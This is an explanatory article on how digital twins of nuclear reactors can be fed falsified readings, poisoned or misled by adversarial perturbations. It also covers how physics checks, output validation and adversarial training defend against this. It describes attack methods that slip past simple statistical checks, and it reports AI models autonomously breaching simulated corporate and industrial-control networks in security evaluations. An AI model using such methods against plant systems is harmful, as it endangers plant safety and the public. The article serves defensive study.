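# Adversarial training, physics checks and output validation as defences for digital twins in nuclear plants

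## What is a nuclear plant's digital twin, and how could it be attacked?

A digital twin of a nuclear plant is a computer model that continually updates itself to match live readings from the plant's sensors. Engineers use these models to estimate conditions where sensors cannot be placed, forecast what the plant will do next, find faults early and, in a few experiments, adjust the plant directly. All of these uses depend on the readings, so someone who can falsify them can make the twin misrepresent the plant's condition. An operator or automatic controller may then act on that false information.

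The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines a digital twin on its *Digital Twins* page as a "virtual representation of an entity, process, or system" that must be "synchronized at a frequency and fidelity sufficient to maintain state concurrence". State concurrence means that the twin matches the plant's actual condition. The definition doesn't set an update rate, which seems right because a twin that predicts pump wear could update once a day, while one that follows reactor power has to update second by second. The NRC also describes the larger system, which consists of the plant, the twin, the data sent from plant to twin, and the actions and recommendations sent back.

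Engineers often sort these systems by the direction in which data flow. A digital model has no automatic connection to the plant, so someone has to update it by hand. A digital shadow receives plant data automatically, but a person has to apply any advice it produces. A digital twin in the strict sense has an automatic link in both directions, so its output can change the plant without human action. *Evaluation of Digital Twin Modeling and Simulation* (Hahn, deCastro and colleagues, 2023), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, uses this division but notes that some people in the industry call all three twins. The NRC's definition is broad enough to include shadows. This broader sense is more useful when the concern is false data, because a shadow that receives false data can still cause harm if a person trusts its output.

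### What twins compute

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) divides a reactor twin's work into forward and inverse problems. In a forward problem, the twin uses the available measurements to work out something that can't be measured directly, such as the temperature inside the core or the distribution of neutrons across it. In an inverse problem, it works out which control-rod movements would produce a condition the operator wants, such as a new power level. The twin also uses the same models to predict the plant's next state and to diagnose faults by comparing its predictions with the sensor readings.

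A physics-based model solves equations for heat, fluid flow and neutron behaviour. Engineers can trace how it reaches a result, but it may take hours to run. A learned model finds patterns in data and runs quickly, but it is prone to errors when the plant moves outside the conditions in the training data. Hybrid twins use both kinds. Their learned part is very often a surrogate model, a fast substitute trained on the results of the slow physics simulation.

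Hahn and colleagues argue that learned models are much harder to verify than physics codes. Neither can be tested on every possible input, because a single 32-bit input can take about 4.3 billion values, two such inputs allow some 18 billion billion combinations, and a plant twin may have thousands. But known equations bound what a physics code does between the tested points, whereas a learned model may respond quite differently to two nearly identical readings.

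### PUR-1, a small reactor with a twin

The most complete published example of a reactor's digital twin in the United States is at Purdue University in Indiana. It models Purdue University Reactor Number One (PUR-1), an underground teaching and research reactor built in 1962. The reactor produces about enough power for ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). Purdue replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019, and it remains the only all-digital reactor with an NRC licence. Purdue researchers finished building the twin in 2023 and have extended it since.

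Theos and colleagues describe the current version as a stack of models that feed one another. One computes temperatures and water flow in the reactor pool. Another simulates the random histories of very many neutrons, and from these it derives the neutron distribution and the effective multiplication factor, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before (a value of exactly 1 means a steady chain reaction). When power changes quickly, a simpler set of equations follows the neutron population as a whole:

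dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) · n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

Here n is the neutron population, ρ the reactivity (how far the chain reaction is from steady, which depends mainly on the control rods), and Λ the average time between neutron generations. The last term adds the delayed neutrons, which come from fission products Cᵢ decaying at rates λᵢ. β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, about 0.75% at PUR-1. The equation is useful to a defender because it links reactor power to rod positions, so a falsified power reading may contradict a genuine rod reading.

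The twin has to refresh every second, but a full simulation run originally took about two hours for the neutron model and 8.6 hours for the heat and flow model. The Purdue group therefore trained faster surrogate models. One predicts the multiplication factor from the rod positions. Another, trained on about 2,500 simulation runs, predicts the neutron distribution on a grid of a million points.

Their accuracy is uneven. The grid surrogate differed from the simulation by 3.62% on average, but by as much as 70% at some points where neutrons are few. It differed from measurements made with gold foils in the reactor by 17.81% on average. When the group ran the whole twin through a complete operating cycle, its predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average, which is respectable for a first system of this kind. However, any check comparing this prediction with the measured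 power has to tolerate gaps of about that size, so it can miss a falsified reading that stays within the same margin.

Under the strict definitions, Purdue has a digital shadow of its PUR-1 reactor and a digital twin of a test rod in the reactor pool. The reactor's data leave through a data diode, a device that lets traffic pass in one direction only, so the twin cannot send commands to the reactor's control system. Its commands go to a separate test installation in the pool, which has its own controller and movable rod. Moving that rod changes the neutron population slightly, and the reactor's instruments detect the change.

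In July 2026 researchers closed such a loop over a long distance. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud data centre in Virginia worked together in real time to adjust PUR-1's power. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small power fluctuations, without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand. The auxiliary rod is probably the test rod that Theos and colleagues describe, though the laboratory does not identify it. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

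Commercial plants are a long way from this. According to Purdue University, other American reactors use digital technology mostly in their sensors and little in their controls. In 2023, Hahn and colleagues expected most nuclear uses to be closer to digital shadows, with maintenance prediction the closest to ready, and judged automatic changes to a plant without human intervention "unacceptable in the current environment". The PUR-1 demonstration has since shown that automatic control can work on a reactor, but a large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, about 300,000 times PUR-1's output.

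The other working examples are even smaller or are not reactors. Power Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear* reports a near-real-time twin from 2023 of Idaho State University's research reactor, which has a thermal power of 5 watts. *Attack Surface Analysis of the Digital Twin* (Spirito, Ly and Veretennikov, 2023) describes a 2022 test in which a twin predicted undesirable conditions and adjusted the controls by itself, but on a non-nuclear test bed. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-dimensional twin at the Georgia Institute of Technology that is connected in both directions to a full plant simulator rather than a physical plant.

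### The path of a reading

Spirito and colleagues divide a twin system into a physical part, a communication part and a digital part. A measurement of reactor power passes through all three, and an attacker could falsify it in any of them.

The twin's data begins at a sensor, whose signal a controller turns into a number. Spirito and colleagues observe that plants have traditionally trusted sensors to be accurate without much further checking. If someone tampers with the device or calibrates it wrongly, the reading is false, and everything downstream treats it as genuine.

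The number next travels over a network to a historian, a database that stores plant readings as they arrive, and from there to the twin. An attacker on this stretch could replace, delay or withhold it. Encryption and authentication help here, but they add delay. In tests at PUR-1, securing and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average, which leaves 610 of every 1,000 milliseconds for the twin to compute and display its results. Neither encryption nor the data diode protects the twin from a reading that was already false when it entered the network. The diode stops an intruder in the twin from reaching the reactor's controls, but it passes false readings outward along with true ones.

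Next is the twin's own data store, which at PUR-1 keeps each signal with its units, sampling rate, time and origin so that engineers can trace where a value came from. Stored readings are also used as training data. Theos and colleagues found that learned models need periodic reassessment, and sometimes retraining, because the reactor drifts away from the conditions they were trained on. Corrupted records can therefore harm a model that is retrained on them long after the readings were taken.

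Inside the twin, software removes outliers, fills gaps and passes the reading to the models. PUR-1's twin includes a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a prediction with a new measurement. For a single directly measured quantity it works like this:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K sets how much weight the measurement gets. If K is 0.3 and a reading is falsely high by 10 units, the estimate rises by 3 units more than it should. False data can therefore enter the twin through the same correction that keeps it matched to the plant. A twin that ignored its measurements would avoid this, but it would no longer track the plant.

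The last stage is the output, which goes to an operator's display or, in a two-way twin, to a controller. An intruder here could alter the advice or the command without changing any readings.

The harm an attack can cause depends on who or what acts on the twin's output. Hahn and colleagues rate the possible consequences of a compromised system from 0 (negligible) to 4 (severe), adapting guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They rate maintenance prediction 0 and intrusion detection 1, because a person decides whether to act on the output. They rate autonomous control 3, which covers accidents that the plant's design already provides for. That rating assumes the twin cannot affect the protection system, the separate equipment that shuts the reactor down when measurements cross set limits.

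### Kinds of attack and attacker

In false data injection, the attacker replaces genuine sensor readings with invented ones. Do and colleagues list it among the attacks that researchers have simulated on nuclear test beds. A replay attack instead uses old, genuine readings to hide what the plant is doing now. Replayed data can be hard to detect because only their timing is wrong. They still carry the plant's real noise and the normal relations between its signals.

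The historical precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to operators during the sabotage, so the plant appeared to be running normally. Stuxnet targeted an enrichment plant rather than a power reactor, and it did not attack a digital twin, but it showed that a capable attacker may put as much effort into deceiving operators as into causing damage.

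An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input that an attacker chooses to make the output wrong. If f is the model and x the genuine readings, the attacker looks for a change δ that pushes f(x + δ) as far as possible from the correct answer while staying within some limit, such as a maximum size or a certain number of sensors. A defence's perturbation set is the set of changes it assumes an attacker can make. False data injection means getting a false value into the system, while "adversarial perturbation" refers to how the attacker chose the value, so one attack can be both.

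Poisoning works more slowly. The attacker corrupts the data engineers use to train or recalibrate the twin, so it models the plant incorrectly and produces wrong results even from genuine measurements.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attack also uses its internal parameters. Secrecy gives little protection, because an attacker who steals a copy of the twin can mount a white-box attack, and Hahn and colleagues advise against assuming that nobody will ever steal one. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack to pass it, are the hardest to defend against. A detector may catch every crude falsification in a test set and still miss one designed to evade it.

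### Residuals, thresholds and the three defences

Most methods for detecting false data start from a residual, the difference between a measured or predicted value and the value expected from another source. The bracketed term in the Kalman filter formula is a residual. Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the defender sets a threshold and raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds it.

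Theos and colleagues give the test for PUR-1. For a single signal it squares the residual ν and divides by its expected variance S:

g = ν²/S

If the noise is normally distributed, g exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in normal operation, equivalent to a gap of about 1.96 standard deviations. At one reading a second, that would still produce about 180 false alarms an hour. The PUR-1 design allows an extra margin above the threshold and can count alarms over a period, which helps distinguish lasting deviations from brief ones. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also allows an attacker to cause larger deviations without triggering an alarm.

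The three defences act at different points on the path. Adversarial training changes the learned model, usually before it enters service. It trains the model on the worst input changes that can be found within the perturbation set, so that false readings move its output less. A physics check acts where readings and outputs meet, and tests whether together they satisfy a physical law such as conservation of energy. Output validation runs continuously in service at the end of the path, testing the twin's outputs on their way to an operator or controller against measurements, limits and past behaviour.

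## How easily can altered readings mislead a twin?

A learned model can be accurate on every ordinary test and still make large errors when someone changes a few of its inputs. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this for four neural operators in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. A neural operator is a surrogate model that maps a whole input function, such as the heat along a wall, to a whole output field, such as the pressure throughout a channel. They report that changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Their data support a narrower conclusion, and the difference affects what each of the three defences can be expected to do.

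### Attacks on a simulated heat exchanger

The researchers simulated fluid flowing through a rectangular channel with a heated wall. This is a generic heat exchanger, not a component of any particular reactor. They ran 1,546 simulations, trained the four models on 1,236 of them and kept the other 310 for testing. Each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes, while a trained model makes a prediction in about two milliseconds.

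Each model takes 102 inputs: the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat flux (heat per unit of wall area) at 100 points along the wall. It predicts pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in all. The four models are about equally good by the usual standard, with average errors between 1.3% and 1.5% on unaltered test cases.

In a black-box attack, a search program then changed one, three, five or ten inputs in each test case, looking for the changes that moved the output furthest. It could replace an input with any value within one standard deviation of that input's training average. Inlet velocity, for example, could range from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, while the simulations covered 4 to 5, so no single reading would look extreme to someone comparing it with the simulated range. The group attacked only its own research models,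 not a plant or a working twin.

Roy and colleagues measure the damage as

E = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the model's output for the genuine readings x, f(x′) is its output for the altered readings x′, and the double bars mean the size of the whole field (the square root of the sum of the squares). An attack succeeds if E exceeds 30%. The table gives the percentage of the 310 test cases in which it did so. The figures in brackets come from random changes of the same kind, with 50 tries per case.

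| Model | 1 input altered | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMONet | 9.4 (0.3) | 13.1 (0.3) | 22.6 (0.3) | 36.1 (0.6) |
| NOMAD | 8.6 (0) | 22.6 (0) | 47.7 (0.6) | 62.3 (1.6) |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 (0.3) | 94.5 (1.0) | 100 (3.9) | 100 (8.7) |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 (0.6) | 25.2 (1.9) | 28.4 (3.9) | 29.6 (8.7) |

S-DeepONet is fragile, since altering three of its 102 readings was nearly always enough to reach the 30% error mark. The other models were much harder to mislead. A single altered reading reached that mark in only about one case in twelve for NOMAD and one in four for POD-DeepONet. The worst errors were 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, 38.3% for MIMONet, 47.7% for NOMAD and 62.8% for S-DeepONet. No single-input attack on any model reached 40%, and the two errors above that level needed at least three altered inputs, or about 3% of the total. The "fewer than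 1%" in the paper's summary applies only to single-input attacks.

Smaller errors were much easier to cause. One altered input shifted the output by more than 10% in 87% of cases for NOMAD and in every case for the other three. A shift of that size could still matter, because a check with margins as wide as the PUR-1 twin needs for reactor power would often miss it. (Errors in power and errors in a flow field are different quantities, so the comparison is rough.)

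These rates are also lower bounds on the success possible within the perturbation set. At a 20% threshold, success against POD-DeepONet fell from 73.6% with three altered inputs to 71.9% with five. An attacker allowed five changes can choose to make only three, so the search must have missed some successful attacks.

Roy and colleagues take the low random rates as proof that the search found real structural weaknesses. The evidence is convincing for S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, where the rate was 94.5% for the search and 1.0% for random changes. I put less weight on the single-input comparison.

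In three of the four models, every successful single-input attack changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. Those are 2 of the 102 inputs, so 50 random tries would change one of them about once. With so few changes to those inputs, random tries would have little effect even on a perfect model. The directed search also had many more tries than the random one.

### Why some models are easier to mislead

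To explain the differences, the group calculates an "effective perturbation dimension", which is roughly the number of inputs that matter. It starts from the sensitivity sᵢ of each input, meaning how far the whole output field moves for a small change in input i, and combines them:

d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If a model has three inputs, all with sensitivity 1, then d = 3²/3 = 3. If only one input has any effect, d = 1. If the sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, then d = 6²/18 = 2, because one input dominates but the others still contribute. When d is low, a few inputs account for most of the model's sensitivity, so an attacker who can change only those readings can still exploit most of it.

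The measured values were 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet, 31.3 for NOMAD and 31.9 for MIMONet. POD-DeepONet's output therefore depends almost entirely on one input, but it isn't the model that fails most often overall. Roy and colleagues conclude that the strength of the sensitivity matters as well as its concentration. They describe POD-DeepONet's sensitivity as weak because it averages 0.0003 over the 102 inputs, compared with 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for NOMAD and MIMONet.

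That average is misleading for a model that ignores 100 of its inputs. The sensitivity of the single most influential input is a fairer figure. By the formula, this is at least the total sensitivity divided by d, or about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet and 0.007 for each of the others. The single-input success rates fall in the same order, from 24.5% for POD-DeepONet to 17.1% for S-DeepONet and 9.4% and 8.6% for the other two. So the measure seems to predict how well a one-reading attack will work, at least across these four models.

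It does less to explain why S-DeepONet collapses when a third reading changes. The likely reason is that the model reads the heat values one after another and carries forward a running summary, so a false value can disturb everything computed from that summary. POD-DeepONet builds each output channel from 32 fixed patterns found in the training data, which limits how far a false input can push it. Roy and colleagues suggest training models to spread their sensitivity more widely, but did not test this. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, though an engineer could easily calculate d for a new surrogate before putting it into service.

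### Model error or a correct response to a false reading?

The error measure compares two outputs of the same model. It doesn't compare the second output with the physics of the altered readings, and this leaves open what went wrong. Let g(x) be the true state of the channel, and g(x′) the state it would be in if the altered readings were true. The twin's total error is then

f(x′) − g(x) = [f(x′) − g(x′)] + [g(x′) − g(x)]

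The first bracket is the model's own error. The second is the effect of the false reading itself, which would be present even with a perfect model. Both mislead an operator, but the distinction matters to a defender because adversarial training can reduce the first and cannot remove the second without training the model to ignore genuine changes. Roy and colleagues come close to this point in a theorem showing that an accurate model inherits the sensitivity of the system it imitates.

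Much of the damage from single-input attacks probably comes from the model responding correctly to a false reading. Suppose the fluid enters at 4.0 metres per second and the attacker changes the reading to 4.77. If that reading were true, velocities in the channel would be about 19% higher, and any pressure difference that grows with the square of velocity would be about 42% higher, so an accurate model should predict a large change.

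By contrast, when an attack on S-DeepONet's heat readings causes a large change in its prediction, nearly all of that change is model error. POD-DeepONet makes almost no use of the heat profile, yet its error on clean data is 1.52%, against 1.45% for S-DeepONet, so the profile must have little influence on pressure and velocity in these simulations. About half of the successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet changed heat values alone, with an average error of 43%, which adversarial training could reduce.

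The size of the damage is harder to determine because the clean and attacked errors seem to use different scales. Successful attacks produced average pressure errors of 51% to 73%. Measured in pascals, even the lower figure would mean an error of around 50,000. Pressures in the training data run only from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so that error would be about thirteen times the whole range, which is implausible. The attack figures almost certainly refer to rescaled outputs, in which each quantity runs from −1 to 1, while the clean error of about 1.5% refers to the original units.

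The models' validation scores allow clean and attacked errors to be compared on the same scale. Their mean squared error was 0.012 to 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.11 to 0.12. If those scores use the rescaled outputs, as is usual in training, the clean relative error is at least 11%. In that case, the worst attacks multiplied the error by at most about three to six, which is still serious for S-DeepONet but less than the 25 to 42 that Roy and colleagues report.

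The paper also warns of displaced hot spots and misjudged thermal margins. The experiment cannot show either effect, because the models were evaluated on pressure and velocity, not temperature.

### Would ordinary checks notice?

Roy and colleagues tested whether the altered outputs would look abnormal. They compared each one with the spread of outputs on clean test cases and counted it as passing if it lay within three standard deviations. Every successful single-input attack passed. With three or more altered inputs, 0% to 28% passed, depending on the model and the number of inputs. The error threshold for a successful attack varied from 10% to 30% in this analysis, so the 100% pass rate includes some attacks that caused only moderate errors.

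The single-input result is less alarming than it sounds. If an attacker reports an ordinary inlet velocity, a good model predicts an ordinary flow for that velocity, which falls within the normal range. The test checks only whether the output is typical of the plant in general. Checking whether it fits the plant's current condition would require a second source of information.

The group argues that its altered readings would also escape detectors that check many input channels together. These detectors usually use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is after allowing for the way they normally vary together. The group reasons that each altered reading lies within one standard deviation of average, so it adds at most 1 to the squared distance, and ten such readings add at most 10, which is far too little to stand out among 102 inputs.

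This would hold if the inputs were independent. For two standardised readings a and b with correlation r, the squared distance is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Two readings can each be ordinary but almost impossible as a pair. Suppose one is one standard deviation high and the other is one standard deviation low. If the two are unrelated (r = 0), their squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 2, which is below a common alarm level for two readings of about 6. If they normally move together with r = 0.99, D² is 200.

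The 100 heat readings are tied together even more tightly than that. In the training data they always follow

q(z) = q_max · sin(πz/H)

where z is the position along a channel of length H, and q_max, the peak heat flux, is the only number that varies. One genuine reading away from the ends fixes the other 99. If the flux halfway along is 14,000 watts per square metre, the flux a quarter of the way along must be about 9,900. An attacker who reports 18,000 there stays within the permitted range and contradicts every other sensor on the wall.

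Even a simple upper limit on flux would catch the altered values near the ends of the channel, where many of them lay. At a point 1% of the way along, the true flux can never exceed about 630 watts per square metre. The lowest value the attack could insert was 6,285, about ten times as much. It counted as ordinary only because the researchers used one average and one standard deviation for all 100 positions.

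A test across channels should therefore catch practically all attacks on three or more inputs in this data set, because only two inputs are not heat readings and any such attack must alter at least one point on the heat profile. Roy and colleagues did not test such a detector when they made their distance argument, but they recommend checks for readings that are "individually plausible but jointly inconsistent". Real heat profiles are noisier and more varied than perfect sine curves, so a detector in a plant would need wider tolerances and would miss more attacks.

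A false inlet velocity or temperature is harder to detect. The simulations varied these two independently of each other and of the heat, so comparing them with the other inputs cannot reveal a false value. Only another instrument or a physical law linking them to other measurements could do so. The altered heat readings that expose real faults in a model are fairly easy to spot, whereas the false inlet readings that pass unnoticed mislead the twin largely because the model responds correctly to them.

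The experiment also leaves out changes over time. Each test case is a single steady state, but a twin in service receives a stream of readings, and a sudden jump in one of them might look suspicious. These data cannot show whether a slower change would escape notice.

### A test bed with a simulator and a real controller

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology had earlier attacked learned twins in a setting closer to a plant. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes a simulator of a generic pressurised-water reactor connected to a real industrial controller, which passes live readings to the twins. The work grew out of Yockey's (2023) thesis, *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems*, which also used a purely virtual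 test bed built on an International Atomic Energy Agency simulator.

The team attacked three kinds of twin. One monitored 70 plant variables for malfunctions, another classified a steam generator's state as steady or changing, and the third predicted the steam generator's readings, including its water flow. They built each twin twice, once with hand-tuned machine learning and once with software that tunes the model automatically. They attacked each version through its training data, its live data and the model itself, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 attacks. Their hypothetical attacker had physical access to the control network during an outage and knew the system thoroughly.

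The clearest results came from poisoning, in which the team falsified one feedwater signal in the stored training records and let the twins retrain. During power changes, average error rose from 0.20 to 5.02 for the hand-tuned forecaster and from 0.014 to 7.18 for the automatically tuned one, which forecast a flow 210 kilograms per second too high. The malfunction detector and the state classifier barely changed, so the detector would have raised no alarm.

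The automatically tuned forecaster's error on its own training data rose much less, from 0.012 to 0.097. Engineers who checked a retrained model only against the same corrupted records would have seen only a small part of the damage. To see the rest, they would need clean records from elsewhere or a comparison with the running plant.

In the attack on live data, the team inserted false controller readings and showed that these could lead to an unnecessary reactor shutdown. Spirito and Lamb give no error figures for this attack comparable to those for poisoning. The test bed did not include the component that would choose control actions, so the suggestion that a bad forecast could lead the system to overfill a steam generator or let it run low is an inference from the forecasts, not an observed result. Spirito and Lamb expect safety systems to compensate and think the most plausible outcome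 is a shutdown followed by an investigation.

The researchers then rated each kind of attack as low, medium or high for likelihood and for impact. Live-data attacks were high risk for both kinds of twin, because the tools are widely available. Training-data attacks had medium likelihood and were high risk only for the hand-tuned twins. Attacks on the models themselves ranked lowest, because they need specialised knowledge and retraining tends to overwrite them.

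These ratings are judgements, and one seems inconsistent with the measurements. Poisoning damaged the automatically tuned forecaster more, yet the report places it in a lower risk category, on the grounds that the resulting errors would trigger a safe shutdown before serious damage. The lower rating therefore reflects protection provided by other equipment rather than by the twin itself.

Spirito and Lamb recommend the three defences considered here, adversarial training, redundant safety checks and continuous validation of outputs, but they tested none of them. Their sample program for an adversarial attack only adds random noise to the readings. Judging by the random baseline in the heat-exchanger study, a defence that withstands random noise may still fail against changes an attacker has chosen.

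### How likely is a capable attacker?

Ratings of how likely an attack is depend on assumptions about what attackers know. In a preliminary study, *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, Chae, Kim and Koo (2024) examine a system that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute is developing to diagnose abnormal plant conditions for operators. They exclude white-box attacks as "highly unlikely" for nuclear plant software because such attacks require extensive knowledge of the model and its data. They do consider black-box attacks and poisoning, and describe tests of both, but do not report success rates.

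Even if leaving out white-box attacks is justified, it removes less of the danger than one might expect. Roy and colleagues also tried a white-box attack on their four models, apparently on a smaller set of cases. Against S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, it succeeded 6% of the time, while the black-box search succeeded 94% of the time. The white-box attack did clearly better only on NOMAD, with 82% against 66% at ten inputs. It was fairly brief, and a more determined version might have done better. Still, the black-box results show that an attacker may not need the model's parameters, but does need to query the twin or a close copy many times and get false values into the twin's input.

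Getting that access is becoming cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than the institute intended.

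A company network also differs from a reactor's control network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports a more relevant result, that an Anthropic model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries. A twin may be easier to reach than the controls. PUR-1's twin, for example, sits on the outer side of the data diode, so the diode doesn't keep intruders away from it.

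The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That includes the American ratings of 2023 and the Korean assumption of 2024. Physical barriers such as a one-way link keep their value however easily attackers can acquire the necessary skills, but organisations should reassess any attack they judged unlikely because few people could carry it out.

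## What does adversarial training do, and how much does it help?

An attacker who can query a twin can search for the false readings that mislead it most. Adversarial training runs a similar search while engineers are still building the model, and trains the model on the readings it finds. It is one of the best-tested defences in machine learning, but most of the tests involve programs that classify photographs. For nuclear twins, the evidence is little more than one experiment on a textbook equation and some older work on a simulated chemical plant.

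Results from photographs also apply poorly to reactors in one respect. Altering a few pixels in a picture of a cat doesn't change the right answer, but a change in a reactor's power reading usually does, unless the reading is false.

### One round of training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ until its average error on the training records is small. Adversarial training does the same for the average worst-case error:

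minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a set of readings, y is the right answer for it, f is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference. S is the perturbation set. *Auto-ART* (2026), which surveys robustness research, credits this min-max form to Madry and colleagues' 2018 work on image classifiers. Chae and colleagues give the same objective for their Korean operator-support system.

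In each round, the program takes a batch of training records and, with the model held fixed, searches for the change to each record within S that raises the loss most. It usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which finds the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back if it has left S, and repeats. The program then adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on the altered inputs. This adjustment alters which changes raise the loss most, so the next round needs a new search.

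Every search step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes photograph classifiers whose developers used three search steps per round, which roughly quadruples the computation needed for training. The tests on those classifiers used 100 steps, because a short search often misses the worst change. A model can therefore do well against the changes used in training and still fail against a more thorough attacker. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) note in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that error under attack is often much larger on new cases than during training.

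### What training does to a linear model

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner search exactly. For a linear model it takes one line. Let the prediction be w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let the attacker move each input by up to ε. Before the attack the error is y − w·x. Moving input i by ε in whichever direction enlarges the error adds ε|wᵢ| to its size, so the worst squared error is

(|y − w·x| + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))²

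Adversarial training can lower the worst-case error by fitting the records better or by making the weights smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this closely resembles Lasso, a standard method that keeps models simple by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights across a range of settings.

Smaller weights are a clear improvement when the large ones had no physical basis. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature and the right output is twice that temperature. Weights of 1 and 1 fit the records perfectly, but so do 11 and −9, because 11x − 9x = 2x. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two models. But if an attacker can change each sensor's reading by up to 0.1 °C, the first model's output shifts by at most 0.2 °C and the second's by up to 2.0 °C. Adversarial training rules out the second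 model without reducing accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that when a model has more parameters than records and ε is small enough, adversarial training produces the model with the smallest weights among those that fit every record exactly.

When a plant really is sensitive to a reading, adversarial training can make the twin less accurate on genuine data. For example, a twin might estimate coolant temperature from reactor power, with both measured as departures from normal. The temperature rises by 2 °C for each 1% of extra power. In the records, power is either 1% above or 1% below normal, and other influences add or subtract 1 °C equally often. Ordinary training finds the correct weight, w = 2. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5% gives w = 1.2. This reduces the average worst-case squared error from 4.0 to 3.2 but raises the average squared error on genuine readings from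 1.00 to 1.64.

If power rises by 5%, the coolant warms by 10 °C, but the adversarially trained twin reports a rise of only 6 °C. This error is dangerous because it understates the warming. The training does reduce the effect of an attack. An attacker who adds 0.5% to the power reading shifts the estimate by 0.6 °C instead of 1.0 °C. This seems a poor trade-off for a plant, where real changes in power are far more common than attacks.

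A larger perturbation set makes the problem worse. Ribeiro and colleagues give a formula for the perturbation size at which training drives all the weights to zero. Here that size is ε = 1%, which is as large as the variation in the records themselves, and beyond it the adversarially trained twin ignores reactor power.

The loss of accuracy depends on scatter in the records. Without the 1 °C of other influences, the same training would leave the weight at 2 until ε reached 1%. Surrogate models may lose less accuracy than models trained on plant records, because they learn from simulations, which have no measurement noise. But surrogate models still have errors of their own, which act much like noise in training.

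### Which answer should the model learn?

The harm in that example came from the label, the answer the model is trained to give. Training altered the power reading but kept the original temperature as the label. That label is correct if the altered reading is false, but wrong if power really changed.

The alternative is to run the physics again for the altered input and train on the result. In the linear example, the recomputed temperature is y + 2δ, and the worst squared error becomes

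(|y − wx| + ε|2 − w|)²

The second term is zero at w = 2, so training keeps the correct weight and accuracy on genuine readings does not fall. But an attacker who adds 0.5% to the reading still shifts the estimate by the full 1 °C.

These recomputed answers are physics-corrected labels. Training on them teaches the model to predict what the plant would do if the altered readings were true, which reduces only the model's own error. Training on the original labels teaches the model to stay close to its answer for the unaltered readings. This also reduces the effect of the false readings, but it can make the model less accurate.

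Neither choice of label works for every altered reading, because a model gives one output for one set of inputs. If the readings describe a state the plant could really be in, the model has to give the correct output for that state, even if someone invented them. But the plant never produces a single spike in an otherwise smooth heat profile, so a model can ignore one without losing accuracy on genuine data. It would make sense to use original labels for impossible combinations of readings and physics-corrected labels for possible ones, but I know of no test of this on a digital twin.

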